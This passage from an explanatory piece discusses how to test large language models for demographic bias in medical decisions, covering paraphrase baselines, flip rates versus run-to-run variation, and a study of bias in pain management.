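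Opposite biases can still cancel out in a signed average, so a tester who expects a model to disadvantage women in cardiac cases and men in psychiatric cases should analyse the two kinds of case separately.

Another objection is that paraphrases can change the meaning. In the paraphrase of Mrs. Carter's note, a "former" nurse may have left the profession without retiring. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes make the baseline too large, so a real demographic effect may not exceed it. People could check the paraphrases as they check the swaps and discard any that change a relevant fact.

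A person's gender always reaches the model through words, so if the word "she" lowers a patient's priority, women are worse off whether or not the model has any concept of gender. Comparing against a matched paraphrase doesn't excuse this effect. The paraphrase measures how the model reacts to edits in general, and a consistent disadvantage attached to "she" should still appear in a signed test.

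Even a flip rate no higher than the ordinary variation between runs doesn't prove that a model is fair. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why with a short equation. For a yes-or-no decision on one case, with each version run once:

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \text{average rerun rate} + \delta^2$$

The rerun rate is how often two runs on the same version disagree, averaged over the two versions, and *δ* is the difference in the probability of "yes". Suppose a model recommends a scan 50% of the time for a man and 60% of the time for an otherwise identical woman. The rerun rates are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the expected flip rate is 50%. The ten-point difference raises the flip rate only one point above the average rerun rate. Basu and Chakraborty therefore overstate their evidence when they treat demographic flip rates within their 5% baseline as a sign that safeguards against demographic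 bias broadly work.

To show that a model is fair, a tester has to rule out differences large enough to matter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models for such differences, using 50 Q-Pain cases and six new ones. In the larger of its two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after correction for the number of tests. The paper also calculates how large a difference the data could rule out. Every difference in pain ratings was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and 237 of the 238 on the Q-Pain cases were within a quarter of a point.

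The results for opioids were much less precise. In the smaller study, on four models, the data could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models offered patients a strong opioid. The models could therefore have treated pain quite differently even though they rated it almost equally.
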